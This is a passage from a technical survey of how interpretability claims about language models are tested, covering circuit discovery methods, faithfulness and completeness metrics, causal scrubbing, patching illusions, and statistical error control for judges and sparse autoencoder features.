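The integrated-gradients version, EAP-IG, averages the gradient over several points between the corrupted and clean inputs. As the activation in the example moves from 0 to 2, the gradients at 0.4, 0.8, 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0 are 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their average is 0.4, and multiplying it by the change of 2 gives an estimated effect of 0.8, close to the true value of 1. More points give a better estimate, but each one needs another backward pass.

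A circuit can look almost right and still lack something essential. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that the smallest EAP circuit containing at least 90% of the nodes in the hand-found indirect-object circuit had a faithfulness of 0%, so it preserved none of the behaviour by itself. On a subject-verb agreement task, an EAP circuit performed much worse than an EAP-IG circuit of the same size, probably because it lacked one crucial edge from the input to the first MLP.

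None of these searches reveals what any part of a circuit does. Conmy and colleagues state that ACDC automates only the search, and that working out each component's function is a separate step.

### Attribution graphs

An attention head or a whole MLP can do many unrelated jobs, which makes its role hard to name. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore built circuits from smaller units that they hoped would be easier to interpret. They trained a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder. Each latent reads from the residual stream at one layer and helps reproduce the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. Substituting the transcoder for the MLPs gives a replacement model. On prompts where the original 18-layer model predicted the next token correctly but not very confidently, the largest replacement model made the same prediction about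 half the time.

For each prompt, Ameisen and colleagues then correct the replacement model so that its output matches the original exactly. They add error nodes, which supply whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce, and fix the attention patterns at the values they had in the original. Because these corrections guarantee the match, it is not evidence that the two models work in the same way. With these values fixed, the input to each latent is a sum of contributions from earlier nodes, which an attribution graph shows as edges. Pruning typically cuts the number of nodes to a tenth and lowers the explained share of the behaviour by about 20%.

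Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku. In their introductory example, the model completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". They grouped latents with related meanings by hand. The graph showed latents for Dallas activating latents for Texas, which combined with latents for capitals to promote "Austin". It also showed a direct route from Dallas to Austin.

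They report that the graphs gave them "satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts" they tried, and that the published cases are successes. That fraction is a rough estimate of how often the method was useful to its developers, not of how often the claims were correct, because a satisfying graph can be wrong.

Some of the failures come from error nodes. An error node contributes to later nodes but has no inputs of its own, so a path can't be traced back beyond it. When Ameisen and colleagues gave the model a malware request disguised with scrambled capital letters, nearly all the nodes on the disguised words were error nodes, so the graph couldn't show what had led the model to refuse.

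Fixing the attention patterns also hides why the model attends to a particular word. If "Aunt Sally" appears in a text and "Aunt" appears again later, the model can predict "Sally" by attending to the word that followed the first "Aunt". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but not why the model attended to it. The same problem would affect the indirect-object task, where most of the circuit found by Wang and colleagues explains why the name movers attend to Mary.

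Because the graph describes the replacement model, the researchers tested it by intervening on the original model. They chose their labels and groups before seeing the results. In the Dallas example, inhibiting the Texas group weakened the latents that promote "Austin", and replacing it with a group for California made the model answer "Sacramento".

These tests are less independent than they look. With attention fixed, the intervention nearly guarantees that one latent's direct effect on another will match the graph, so the informative results are the effects further along the chain and on the final answer. The researchers often had to push latents well below zero to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

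A broader check on the 18-layer model ablated every latent in each graph across 20 prompts. The graphs' estimates of how much one latent influences another had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the measured effects. But when Ameisen and colleagues compared how disturbances spread through the corrected replacement model and the original, the two matched reasonably well one layer later and much worse over several layers, so the graphs are a better guide to nearby effects than to long chains of effects.

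The labels are a separate source of error. For addition, the researchers could plot a latent's activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers below 100, which exposed numerous mistakes in labels they had written from example texts. They had labeled one latent as responding to any sum ending in 5, but it responds only to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. Both labels fit 36 + 59, but only the mistaken one fits 32 + 53. Most subjects don't allow such a complete check, and the researchers expect labels there to be worse.

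### Circuits of plain neurons

The error nodes exist because a second model replaces the MLPs. Arora and colleagues avoided this by tracing circuits through the network's own neurons. They used the neurons' activations, whereas earlier comparisons had often used the MLP's output, which mixes the neurons' signals together. This made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also used an attribution method called RelP, which replaces the network's nonlinear steps with linear approximations when it calculates the gradients. RelP needed one backward pass, while their integrated-gradients method used ten.

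The researchers tested RelP on Llama 3.1 8B with sentence openings such as "The parents", which the model should continue with "are" rather than "is". About 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb when the researchers set the other neurons to their average values. This is a strong result about which neurons matter, but the connections between them are less compact. When the researchers selected edges as well as neurons, they needed about 100,000 edges to preserve more than 80% of the behaviour. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed when it calculates scores, so it doesn't explain why the model attends where it does.

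Arora and colleagues then repeated the Dallas example in the chat version of the same model. Their method found 257 neurons with high scores, and they hand-picked 23 whose descriptions, written by a language model in an earlier project, seemed especially meaningful. The 23 fell into the same six groups that Lindsey and colleagues had found in Claude. This agreement is interesting because the two studies used different models and units. But Arora and colleagues knew the earlier groups when they chose the neurons, so the agreement is weak evidence that the six groups are the natural way to divide the circuit.

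Steering gives better evidence for the roles. The researchers multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4, chosen separately for each group. Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in the way their labels suggested. For example, suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group didn't change the top answer. In a wider test on 50 questions about capitals, adjusting a single "say a capital" neuron switched the top answer from the capital to the state in most cases.

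The labels are still less precise than the diagram suggests. One of the two neurons in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and the other to various places in Texas. The six-part account also leaves out the other 234 neurons that scored highly enough to be in the circuit.

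## Testing a circuit

Researchers can test a circuit by disabling the rest of the network and checking whether the behaviour it is meant to explain remains. A circuit that passes may still omit parts that the network uses or include parts that it doesn't need. The result can also depend on how the researchers disable the rest.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues tested their 26-head circuit for the indirect-object task against three criteria. F(C) is the average logit difference between the right and wrong names when the circuit C runs normally and every other head's output is replaced with its average. They took these averages over prompts with the same templates but three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar and removes information about which name occurs twice. M is the whole model, and C∖K is the circuit without the parts in a set K.

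The first criterion, faithfulness, is that the circuit should perform about as well as the model, so this gap should be small:

|F(M) − F(C)|

The gap between the 26-head circuit's logit difference and the whole model's was 0.46. The whole model's was 3.56, so the circuit preserved 87% of the behaviour. A large gap usually means that the circuit lacks something essential, but a circuit with a small gap can still contain unnecessary parts, because even the whole network has a gap of zero.

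Faithfulness can also miss an omission. Suppose a network has two identical routes to an answer and needs only one. A circuit containing one route is perfectly faithful, but it leaves out half of the mechanism. Completeness is the requirement that the circuit and the model stay similar when the researcher removes the same parts from both. For every set K of parts in the circuit, this should be small:

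|F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)|

If K makes up the circuit's only route, the circuit fails when K is removed, while the model still succeeds by the other route. The large gap in performance reveals that the circuit is missing that other route.

Minimality concerns unnecessary parts. For every part v in the circuit, there should be some K that makes this large:

|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))|

The set K is there because a part with a backup looks useless if the researcher removes it alone.

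Wang and colleagues compared their circuit with a cruder one that left out the backup and negative name movers and a few other heads. The cruder circuit matched the model more closely than the full one did, with a gap of only 0.1. This is probably because some of the missing heads raise the right answer's score and others lower it, so the omissions partly cancel. The full circuit did better on completeness tests that removed random sets of heads or whole classes, where only it stayed close to the model. But 26 heads have about 67 million subsets, and a search that built up K one head at a time found sets with a gap of up to 3.09 for the full circuit. That is 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete.

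Every head passed the minimality test, although for some the largest effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference. None of the three criteria tests the roles assigned to the heads, so the scores would have been the same if the heads were right but every one had been mislabelled.

### When the network makes up for a missing part

Wang and colleagues suspected that the backup heads were a product of dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of the network. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another often compensated, even in models trained without dropout. It also found that late MLP layers lower the score of the leading token. This could also soften the effect of an ablation, because the MLPs would lower that token's score less after a head supporting it was removed.

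Because of this kind of self-repair, two measures of a head's importance can differ: how much the head adds directly to the right token's score, and how much the score falls when we ablate the head. If a head adds 2 directly and ablating it lowers the score by only 0.5, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 1.5. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measured self-repair for the heads of Pythia-1B on a million tokens of the model's training text. Many heads showed it, including some in the last layer, which no attention or MLP layer follows. The final normalisation, which rescales the residual stream, is one of the few remaining steps that could compensate for ablating those last-layer heads.

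Self-repair also appeared in models of other sizes and families, but it was partial and varied between heads. A circuit could therefore omit a main component, include its backups and still be faithful.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests claims about what the parts of a network compute as well as which parts matter. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced the method, which works by swapping inputs. If a part only detects whether a number is above 3, replacing one number above 3 with another in that part's input should not make the network perform worse.

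Suppose a network reads three numbers, x, y and z. The hypothesis is that part A works out whether x is above 3, part B works out whether y is above 3, the network answers "yes" if either is true, and part C doesn't matter. The test goes as follows:

1. Pick a reference input, such as (5, 2, 7).
2. Run A on a random input whose x is also above 3, such as (8, 1, 0).
3. Run B on a random input whose y is also 3 or less, such as (1, 3, 9).
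4. Run C on any random input.
5. Let the rest of the network combine these outputs, and measure its loss (its prediction error) against the right answer for the reference input.
6. Repeat for many reference inputs and average the loss.

If A itself depends on earlier parts, the researcher does the same with A's inputs, and so on back to the start of the network. Each path through the network gets its own inputs, so the work can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis. The usual score is the percentage of loss recovered:

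loss recovered = (scrubbed loss − random loss) / (original loss − random loss) × 100%

The random loss is the network's loss when we shuffle its outputs so that they no longer match the right answers. A score of 100% means that the swaps did not raise the average loss. Scores can exceed 100% or fall below zero, so the number isn't really a fraction.

The post *causal scrubbing results on induction heads* applied the method to the standard account of induction heads in a small two-layer model. Suppose a text contains "Dursley", split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley", and later repeats "Durs". On the standard account, a head in the first layer has marked "ley" as the token that follows "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to "ley" because of that mark and copies it. On this account, the induction head's query depends only on the current token, its key only on the mark,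 and its value only on the token it copies.

In this test, 0% meant the loss when the induction heads saw unrelated text, and 100% meant the loss of the intact model. The claims about the query, key and value recovered 51%, 79% and 90% of the loss when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together. The researchers then loosened the hypothesis, for example by letting the query and key depend on the last three tokens. Their loosest version recovered 91%, and a more specific one recovered 86%. They preferred the more specific one because a less specific hypothesis allows fewer swaps and is easier to pass, to the point that the hypothesis "everything matters" would score 100%.

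The method can also give a false hypothesis a perfect score. Researchers showed this with synthetic graphs, small computations they had designed themselves. One graph was supposed to add up a list of numbers, the last of which was always 1 or −1, but its answer was always 2 too high. The false hypothesis was that the graph ignored the last number, so scrubbing replaced that number at random. Half the time the number stayed the same and the error was still 2. A quarter of the time 1 became −1, which corrected the answer. In the remaining quarter −1 became 1 and the error rose to 4. The average error was still 2, so the hypothesis recovered 100% of the loss.

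Checking the loss on each input would have exposed this cancellation. Such cancellation is more likely when a network does its task badly, because the swaps then have more room to improve some answers. On a graph that added four digits without error, the researchers tested a hypothesis for each of the 24 possible orders of addition, and the loss rose with the number of mistakes in the hypothesis. But causal scrubbing can't distinguish two accounts of a part that always give the same output. If the hypothesis is that some part sorts a list, the test can't show which sorting method it uses.

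Intermediate scores are hard to interpret too. In a comment on the Redwood Research post a few months later, one of the developers gave typical scores of 20% and 50% for two explanations and wrote, "I don't really know what those numbers mean." In a later review, the same researcher said these results helped persuade the team to give up interpretability research.

### Statistical tests of published circuits

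One way to make a circuit's score meaningful is to compare it with the score expected by chance. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez et al., 2024) proposes three strict tests of this kind.

The equivalence test counts how often the circuit does better than the full model on a prompt. If they are equivalent, each should do better about half the time, and a circuit fails when the data show that its share is outside 40% to 60%. The independence test removes the circuit and measures how well the rest of the network does on each prompt. If the circuit contained everything the model uses for the task, these results should be unrelated to the full model's.

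The minimality test first estimates how much removing a useless connection changes performance. Shi and colleagues added a random path to the circuit, removed one of the new connections and recorded the change in performance. They repeated this thousands of times. A connection in the circuit counts as unnecessary if the data show that more than 10% of these removals have at least as large an effect as removing that connection.

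The tests covered six circuits. Two are in models made with Tracr, a tool that compiles a short program into the weights of a transformer, so their correct circuits are known. Two more, the induction and docstring circuits, are in small transformers. The docstring circuit predicts the next variable name in a description of a Python function. GPT-2 small contains the other two, the indirect-object circuit and the "greater-than" circuit, which completes a span of years with a later year.

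| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Tracr circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Docstring | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Some of these failures are less serious than they seem, because a circuit that does very slightly worse than the model on every prompt fails the equivalence test. The test also passes circuits that are far too strong on half the prompts and far too weak on the other half. Passing the equivalence or independence test means only that the data didn't show a difference, which is more likely with few prompts. Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often these tests miss a real difference.

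The circuits did much better when compared with random circuits. The indirect-object and greater-than circuits were more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. But Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the connections from the indirect-object circuit, and about half from the greater-than circuit, with little effect on faithfulness. The indirect-object circuit passed Wang and colleagues' minimality test partly because that test was easier. It was applied to whole heads, and the team could choose, for each head, the set K that made it look most important.

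When Shi and colleagues replaced activations with those from a similar prompt, replacing only the greater-than or indirect-object circuit did more damage than replacing the whole model. This did not happen when they replaced activations with zeros. Presumably, replacing everything gives the model's coherent answer to the other prompt, whereas replacing a part mixes the two prompts.

### How the replacement changes the verdict

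Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, scored the indirect-object circuit in several reasonable ways. Wang and colleagues' method gave 87%. The score fell when Miller and colleagues used activations from individual prompts instead of averages, and when they ablated heads at every token position. When they replaced individual connections at the positions the circuit specifies, which fits the original claim best, the median was well over 100%, meaning the circuit favoured the right name more strongly than the model did. Results also varied widely between prompts, so the circuit matched the model on average but not on many single prompts.

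Even when a network's workings are completely known, the correct circuit can depend on what replaces the signals outside it. Miller and colleagues give the example of a Tracr model that reports what share of the characters so far are "x". One of its connections carries only information about each token's position, which the model needs but which is the same for every input. Replacing the connection's signal with zeros destroys this information, so the circuit must include the connection. Replacing it with the signal from another input changes nothing, so the circuit can leave the connection out. Conmy and colleagues had counted such omissions as errors when they scored three search methods. When Miller and colleagues used the same kind of replacement for the search and for the reference circuit, all three methods recovered the reference circuit perfectly.

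Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, tested whether faithfulness at least ranks circuits correctly. They compared pairs of circuits of equal size, because a larger circuit tends to preserve more of the behaviour. Each circuit's faithfulness score was based on the KL divergence between its predictions and the intact model's on 100 prompts. Its behaviour score, measured on 100 other prompts, was usually how often it gave the same answer as the intact model. For the greater-than task, the behaviour score was how often the circuit chose a later year. They counted a pair as misranked if the circuit with the higher faithfulness score had the lower behaviour score.

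Geng and colleagues first made circuits by hand, to test the scoring separately from the search. They took the published circuits for four language tasks and the built-in circuits of ten small models with known mechanisms, and replaced anywhere from one part to 75% of the parts with others. When both scores used activations from other prompts, faithfulness misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of circuits, depending on the language task. When the faithfulness score used zeros instead, the rate on the greater-than task rose from 4.4% to 53.4%, no better than chance. In the misranked pairs, the circuit with the higher faithfulness score did worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points.

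They then compared the circuits that four search methods found for the same four tasks, computing both scores with activations from other prompts. Edge-SP, the only method not yet described, trains a mask that determines which connections to keep.

| Search method | Pairs misranked | Average loss in the misranked pairs |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points |
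| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points |

The losses are small, and Geng and colleagues counted a pair as misranked however small the gap. They ran each of the 100 test prompts with three different sources of replacement activations, so a one-point gap is a difference of only three runs out of 300, and some pairs may have swapped places by chance. These rates mainly show that a small lead in faithfulness is a poor reason to choose one circuit over another. Larger mistakes were more common when the faithfulness score used zeros. Among the misranked pairs of hand-made circuits for the language tasks, 65% lost at least five points with zeros, compared with 12% with activations from other prompts.

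The behaviour score is also measured under ablation. To see what a circuit does by itself, Geng and colleagues always replaced everything else with activations from other prompts. The 53.4% is therefore a disagreement between two kinds of ablation, and it is evidence against ablating with zeros only if using activations from other prompts is the better guide. There is some evidence that it is, since the known circuits in the ten small models agreed with their models on 97 to 100% of answers, and agreement generally fell as Geng and colleagues replaced more parts. But they acknowledge that a circuit can give the same answers as a model by a different mechanism.

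They attribute the misrankings to what they call context distortion. The parts of a circuit still receive signals from outside it. When a researcher replaces those signals, the parts compute on inputs they would never normally get, and the circuit can score well because it works with the replacement signals.

To test this, Geng and colleagues chose 100 misranked pairs with a gap of at least half a point that persisted on new prompts. They restored the intact model's signals on some connections outside the circuits and checked whether faithfulness now ranked the pair correctly. For each pair they tried up to 50 random sets of connections, counting a success only if the same set also worked on the held-out prompts. They succeeded for 96 of the 100 pairs, and for 60 of them, restoring about 5% of the groups of connections was enough.

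This is good evidence that the replaced signals affect the ranking. It is weaker evidence that restoring them makes the ranking more accurate, because the restored signals may give a circuit information that it couldn't compute itself. Because the search makes 50 attempts per pair, it would also help to know how often it can reverse a correct ranking.

### The dispute over subspace patching

Researchers can also patch a single direction in a layer instead of a whole head or connection. If copying only that part of the activation from one input to another changes the network's answer, they may conclude that it stores the relevant information there. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) argued that this conclusion can be wrong.

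Their example is a small network with three hidden neurons, which we can give concrete numbers. The first neuron copies the input but has no connection to the output. The second is always 0 and connects to the output with weight 2. The third copies the input and connects to the output with weight 1. The network's output therefore equals its input and comes entirely from the third neuron. For an input of 1, the neurons' values are (1, 0, 1), and for an input of 5, they are (5, 0, 5).

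We can also patch from the second input into the first along the direction that mixes the first two neurons equally. The two inputs differ by (4, 0, 4), and the component of this difference along the direction is (2, 2, 0). The neurons become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The direction seems to carry the input, but the first neuron is disconnected and the second is normally inactive. The patch activates the second neuron because the first neuron differs between the two inputs.

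Makelov and colleagues propose removing the disconnected part of the direction and patching again. In this example, only the second neuron remains, and it is 0 on both inputs, so the effect disappears. A surviving effect would have been evidence against an illusion. They also suggest checking whether the remaining part varies much across normal inputs.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the definition is too broad. Even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions, they argue, so the checks can reject good explanations. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions.

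*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) gives a more general account. It compares the effect of patching a direction with that of patching the whole state containing it. Patching the whole state requires no training. If we split a state into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching each part add up to approximately the effect of patching the whole state. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest pushes the output the other way. In the three-neuron example, patching the first two neurons together leaves the output at 1 because patching the mixed direction raises it by 4 and patching the perpendicular direction lowers it by 4.

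Methods that learn a direction often reward a larger effect, so they tend to find parts like this. Tanyel and Ayvaz used distributed alignment search, a common method, to train directions on the last state before the output, where patching the whole state has exactly the same effect as changing the input. On a film-review task in a small Qwen model, patching the learned direction had three times that effect. Across fourteen models, most of the excess disappeared when they trained the directions to match the whole state's effect instead of maximising the effect. They also cite an earlier study by Tigges and colleagues, in which a learned direction for sentiment scored 109.8% on a measure where patching the whole state scores 100%.

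The training objective produces much of the excess in these results, as Wu and colleagues suspected. A large effect is also poor evidence that a direction carries the information, as Makelov and colleagues warned. But an excess doesn't prove that a direction is spurious, because networks contain parts that work against each other, like the name movers and negative name movers. Patching one side alone will have more effect than patching both.

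### Checking every step

Most of these tests judge a circuit by the network's final output. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations*, also check the steps in between. They treat an interpretation as a short program with the same number of steps as the network. A function α translates the network's activations into the program's symbols, and a function γ translates symbols back into activations. Four axioms then state what a valid interpretation must satisfy:

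| | One step at a time | All steps up to a given point |
|---|---|---|
| Compare internal values | Given the network's own previous state, the program's next step gives the value that α reads from the network | The program, run from the start, has the value that α reads from the network |
| Compare final outputs | Replacing one network step with the program's step, using γ, leaves the output unchanged | Replacing all the steps so far leaves the output unchanged |

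Each condition has to hold with a probability of at least 1 − ε. For example, the condition in the top right is

Pr[ α(network after i steps) = program after i steps ] ≥ 1 − ε

The researcher estimates ε, with a confidence interval, as the share of test inputs that violate the condition. ε measures how often one interpretation fails across inputs, not how often a method produces wrong interpretations.

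The right-hand column is needed because errors accumulate. If each of ten steps is wrong on 5% of inputs, the whole program could be wrong on as many as 50%, or about 40% if the errors are independent. Similarly, the three claims about induction heads each recovered at least half of the loss when tested separately, but only 35% when tested together. According to Palumbo and colleagues, a well-known analysis of a network that does modular addition checked its steps only one at a time.

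They applied the axioms to that network and to a two-layer transformer they trained to decide whether a logical formula with ten clauses and five variables can be true. They found that the transformer's first layer groups the formula into clauses and the second effectively tries the possible assignments of true and false. The axioms held for both interpretations with small error rates.

Comparing internal values can expose an account that gets the right answers by the wrong steps, which comparing outputs might miss. But the check can't distinguish between methods of carrying out a step the researcher has chosen, so if one step is "sort the list", any sorting method will pass. If α is a powerful enough function, it could compute the program's value from the activations even when the network never does, and only the replacement tests would then show whether the network uses that value.

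The approach also needs a program that accounts for the whole computation, which is feasible for small networks trained on a single task. The indirect-object circuit does not meet this requirement, because Wang and colleagues left the MLPs running without explaining what they do.

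## Estimating a method's error rate and comparing two methods

The tests so far evaluate one candidate at a time. To estimate how often a method's candidates are wrong, researchers have to judge many of them by the same standard. The estimate depends on which candidates they check, who judges them and how many tests they run.

### Sampling and judging

Researchers first define the population, which might be every latent in one dictionary that fires at least once in a million tokens and that the method has described. If the method throws away descriptions with low scores, the population includes only latents whose descriptions it keeps, because the error rate is the share of accepted candidates that are wrong.

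They then draw a random sample from that population. Hand-picked latents, like the one for Arabic script, can't replace a random sample, and neither can the top of an importance ranking, which in GPT-2 was mostly artefacts.

Researchers write down what will count as wrong before they see any results. For example, they might count a description of a latent as wrong if fewer than half of the texts written to fit it activate the latent. They also need a rule for unclear cases. If the judge rejects 60 of 200 candidates and can't decide on another 10, the error rate is 30% or 35%, depending on whether the researchers count those 10 as right or wrong.

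The judge should not know which method produced a candidate, what score it received or which verdict the researchers hope for.

Suppose the judge rejects 60 of 200 candidates and has no unclear cases. The estimated error rate is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 24% to 37%. The interval accounts only for random sampling error. A sample of 800 with the same share of rejections would narrow it to about 27% to 33%, but would not reduce any bias in the judge.

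### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If the judge is a language model, experts can check some of its verdicts to find out how often it errs. Suppose the judge rejects a share s = 80% of wrong candidates and also a share f = 15% of right ones. If θ is the true error rate, the share p that the judge rejects is

p = sθ + f(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p − f) / (s − f) = (0.30 − 0.15) / (0.80 − 0.15) ≈ 0.23

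The corrected error rate is therefore about 23%. We can check this with 1,000 candidates, 231 of them wrong. The judge rejects 185 of the wrong ones and 115 of the 769 right ones, for a total of 300.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests, and Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend it for language models used as judges in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025). The uncorrected rate can be too high or too low. With this judge, a true error rate of 5% would appear as 18%, and a true error rate of 90% would appear as 74%. The judge's mistakes make good and bad methods look more alike than they are.

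The correction adds uncertainty, because s and f are themselves estimates. If experts found m₁ wrong candidates and m₀ right ones in the set they checked, and the judge assessed n candidates in the main sample, the standard error of the corrected rate is approximately

√( p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁ ) / (s − f)

With 100 wrong and 100 right candidates in the checked set, the interval that Lee and colleagues recommend runs from about 9% to 36%, twice as wide as the uncorrected one. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty in f, because most candidates are right and a small error in f affects many of them. Experts should therefore spend more time on right candidates than on wrong ones. Lee and colleagues suggest checking about ten of each first and using the results to decide how to divide the rest.

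Dividing by s − f also magnifies every other error. If a judge rejects 50% of wrong candidates and 40% of right ones, a one-point error in p becomes a ten-point error in θ. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, advises reporting s − f beside any corrected figure and, when s − f is low, treating every estimate with more caution instead of looking for a better formula.

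The judge must also make mistakes at the same rate on the checked candidates as on the others. Researchers who can't afford many expert labels might estimate s from planted errors, such as descriptions attached to the wrong latents, but these are probably easier to spot than natural errors. If the judge catches 80% of planted errors but only 60% of natural ones, the true error rate in our example is 33%, not the estimated 23%.

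### Testing thousands of latents at once

Researchers often search a whole dictionary for latents related to some task. Suppose 100 of 10,000 latents are related to the task, and researchers test each latent for an association with the task's labels. They accept a latent if an association that strong would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. If the test detects 80% of the related latents (a power of 80%), it accepts 80 of them, along with 5% of the 9,900 unrelated latents, which is 495. About 86% of the 575 accepted latents are then false positives.

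The 5% is the share of unrelated latents that pass the test. The error rate is the share of passing latents that are unrelated, so it depends on how common related latents are. If 2,000 of the 10,000 latents were related, 1,600 of them would pass the same test along with 400 unrelated ones, and the error rate would be 20%.

The oldest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of even one false find below 5%, but it misses most of the related latents. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead controls the false discovery rate, which is the expected share of false finds among all finds. It sorts the latents by p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce an association at least as strong. With m tests and a target rate q, it accepts the k latents with the smallest p-values, where k is the largest number for which

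kth smallest p-value ≤ kq / m

Suppose the 20th smallest p-value is 0.0002. Among 10,000 unrelated latents, we would expect about two p-values that small, and two out of 20 is 10%. If all 100 related latents in the example are equally strongly related and the test statistics follow a normal distribution, the three rules give roughly these results:

| Rule | Related latents found | Unrelated latents accepted |
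|---|---|---|
| 5% for each test | 80 | 495 |
| Bonferroni at 5% | 4 | 0.05 on average |
| Benjamini–Hochberg at 10% | 18 | 2 |

The third rule gives a list that researchers can mostly trust, but it misses 82 of the 100 related latents. The 10% is an average over many repetitions of the study, so the list from any one study may contain a larger share of false finds.

### Knockoffs

Latents are often correlated. A latent that has nothing to do with a film review's sentiment can still pass a test for sentiment because it tends to fire alongside one that does. Knockoffs can control the false discovery rate despite these correlations. A knockoff is an artificial column of activations for a latent. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the real column, but the researcher generates it without using the labels, so it contains no information about them beyond what the real latents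 contain.

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, applied the method to an SAE with 32,768 latents for one layer of Pythia-70M, a small language model. The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews, each labelled positive or negative. Enkhbayar kept the 512 latents with the highest average activation, made a knockoff for each, and fitted one classifier to all 1,024 columns. The statistic for latent j compares the sizes of two weights in the classifier:

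Wⱼ = |weight of latent j| − |weight of its knockoff|

An irrelevant latent is as likely to lose to its knockoff as to beat it. The number of latents with W at or below −t is therefore an estimate of how many irrelevant latents have W at or above t. The rule is to select every latent with W ≥ t, using the smallest t for which

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) / (number with W ≥ t) ≤ q

With q = 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and the rule selected 129 latents. At most 11 latents could have had W ≤ −0.158, since (1 + 11)/129 is 9.3% and a twelfth would have raised the ratio above 10%.

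Enkhbayar concludes that about 25% of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and that the other 75% "represent noise or spurious correlations". The second claim doesn't follow, because the procedure limits false selections but not misses. The procedure also counts a latent as relevant only if it adds information that the other 511 lack. If two latents fire on "terrible", the classifier may give nearly all the weight to one, and the other will look irrelevant. A relevant latent can also be missed because its knockoff is almost a copy of it, which happens with this recipe when the latents are strongly correlated.

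The published figures give slight evidence of such misses. Of the 383 latents that the rule rejected, 203 had a positive W and 180 did not. We would expect a surplus of positive values if some of the rejected latents were relevant, although chance could easily produce one this small. A latent that has no bearing on the sentiment of film reviews could still reliably detect French text or Python code. The 512 latents were the most active 1.6% of the dictionary, so the result doesn't apply to typical latents.

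The 10% figure for the selected latents is also less reliable than it looks. The guarantee requires knockoffs that match the true distribution of the latents. Enkhbayar drew them from a normal distribution, but SAE latents are never negative and many are zero on most text. The study used one random draw of knockoffs, and another draw could lead to a different set of selected latents. Enkhbayar measured the classifier's 77.4% accuracy on the same sentences used to fit it, so it isn't evidence that the selected latents would predict sentiment in new reviews. Enkhbayar also treats the latents with the most negative W as misleading features, but some irrelevant latents will have a strongly negative W by chance.

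### Why association is not use

Even if the guarantee holds and at least 90% of the selected latents are associated with sentiment, the network might not use them, as Enkhbayar acknowledges.

Suppose two internal signals, a and b, are equal on every natural text. One network outputs a, a second outputs b and a third outputs 2a − b. Their outputs match on every natural text, so someone who only observes them can't tell the networks apart. But setting a to zero lowers the first network's output by a, leaves the second's unchanged and lowers the third's by 2a. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove a general version of this. If an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which they don't naturally vary, the observations are compatible with an effect of any size and either sign.

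Guo and colleagues then measured how much this matters, using SAEs for models from the GPT-2, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 families on eleven tasks. They ablated single latents and compared the change in the right answer's score with two predictions, one from a linear probe that related the latent's natural activation to the score and one from the gradient. Among ablations that had any effect, the gradient predicted the direction of the change correctly in 91–97% of cases and the probe in 17–35%. The probe did worse than the 50% expected from random guessing, probably in part because it read only the last token and so predicted no change for latents that fire only on earlier tokens.

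In one example from Guo and colleagues, Gemma 2 9B assigns a probability of 0.349 to "Turkish" after the prompt "In Turkey, people commonly speak". Ablating the latent with the strongest association barely changed this probability. Ablating the 23rd latent on the list raised it to 0.403, although this disturbed the activations only a quarter as much. They chose this example after the main analysis because it shows the contrast.

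*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) measures how often an association between a latent and a token holds up under ablation. The researchers trained SAEs on four layers of two Pythia models and linked each latent to the next token most over-represented when it fired. A latent passed this step if that token was more than four times as common as usual. They used separate data to train the SAEs, link latents to tokens and test the links by ablation, so that a chance pattern in one set would not be counted as evidence for itself.

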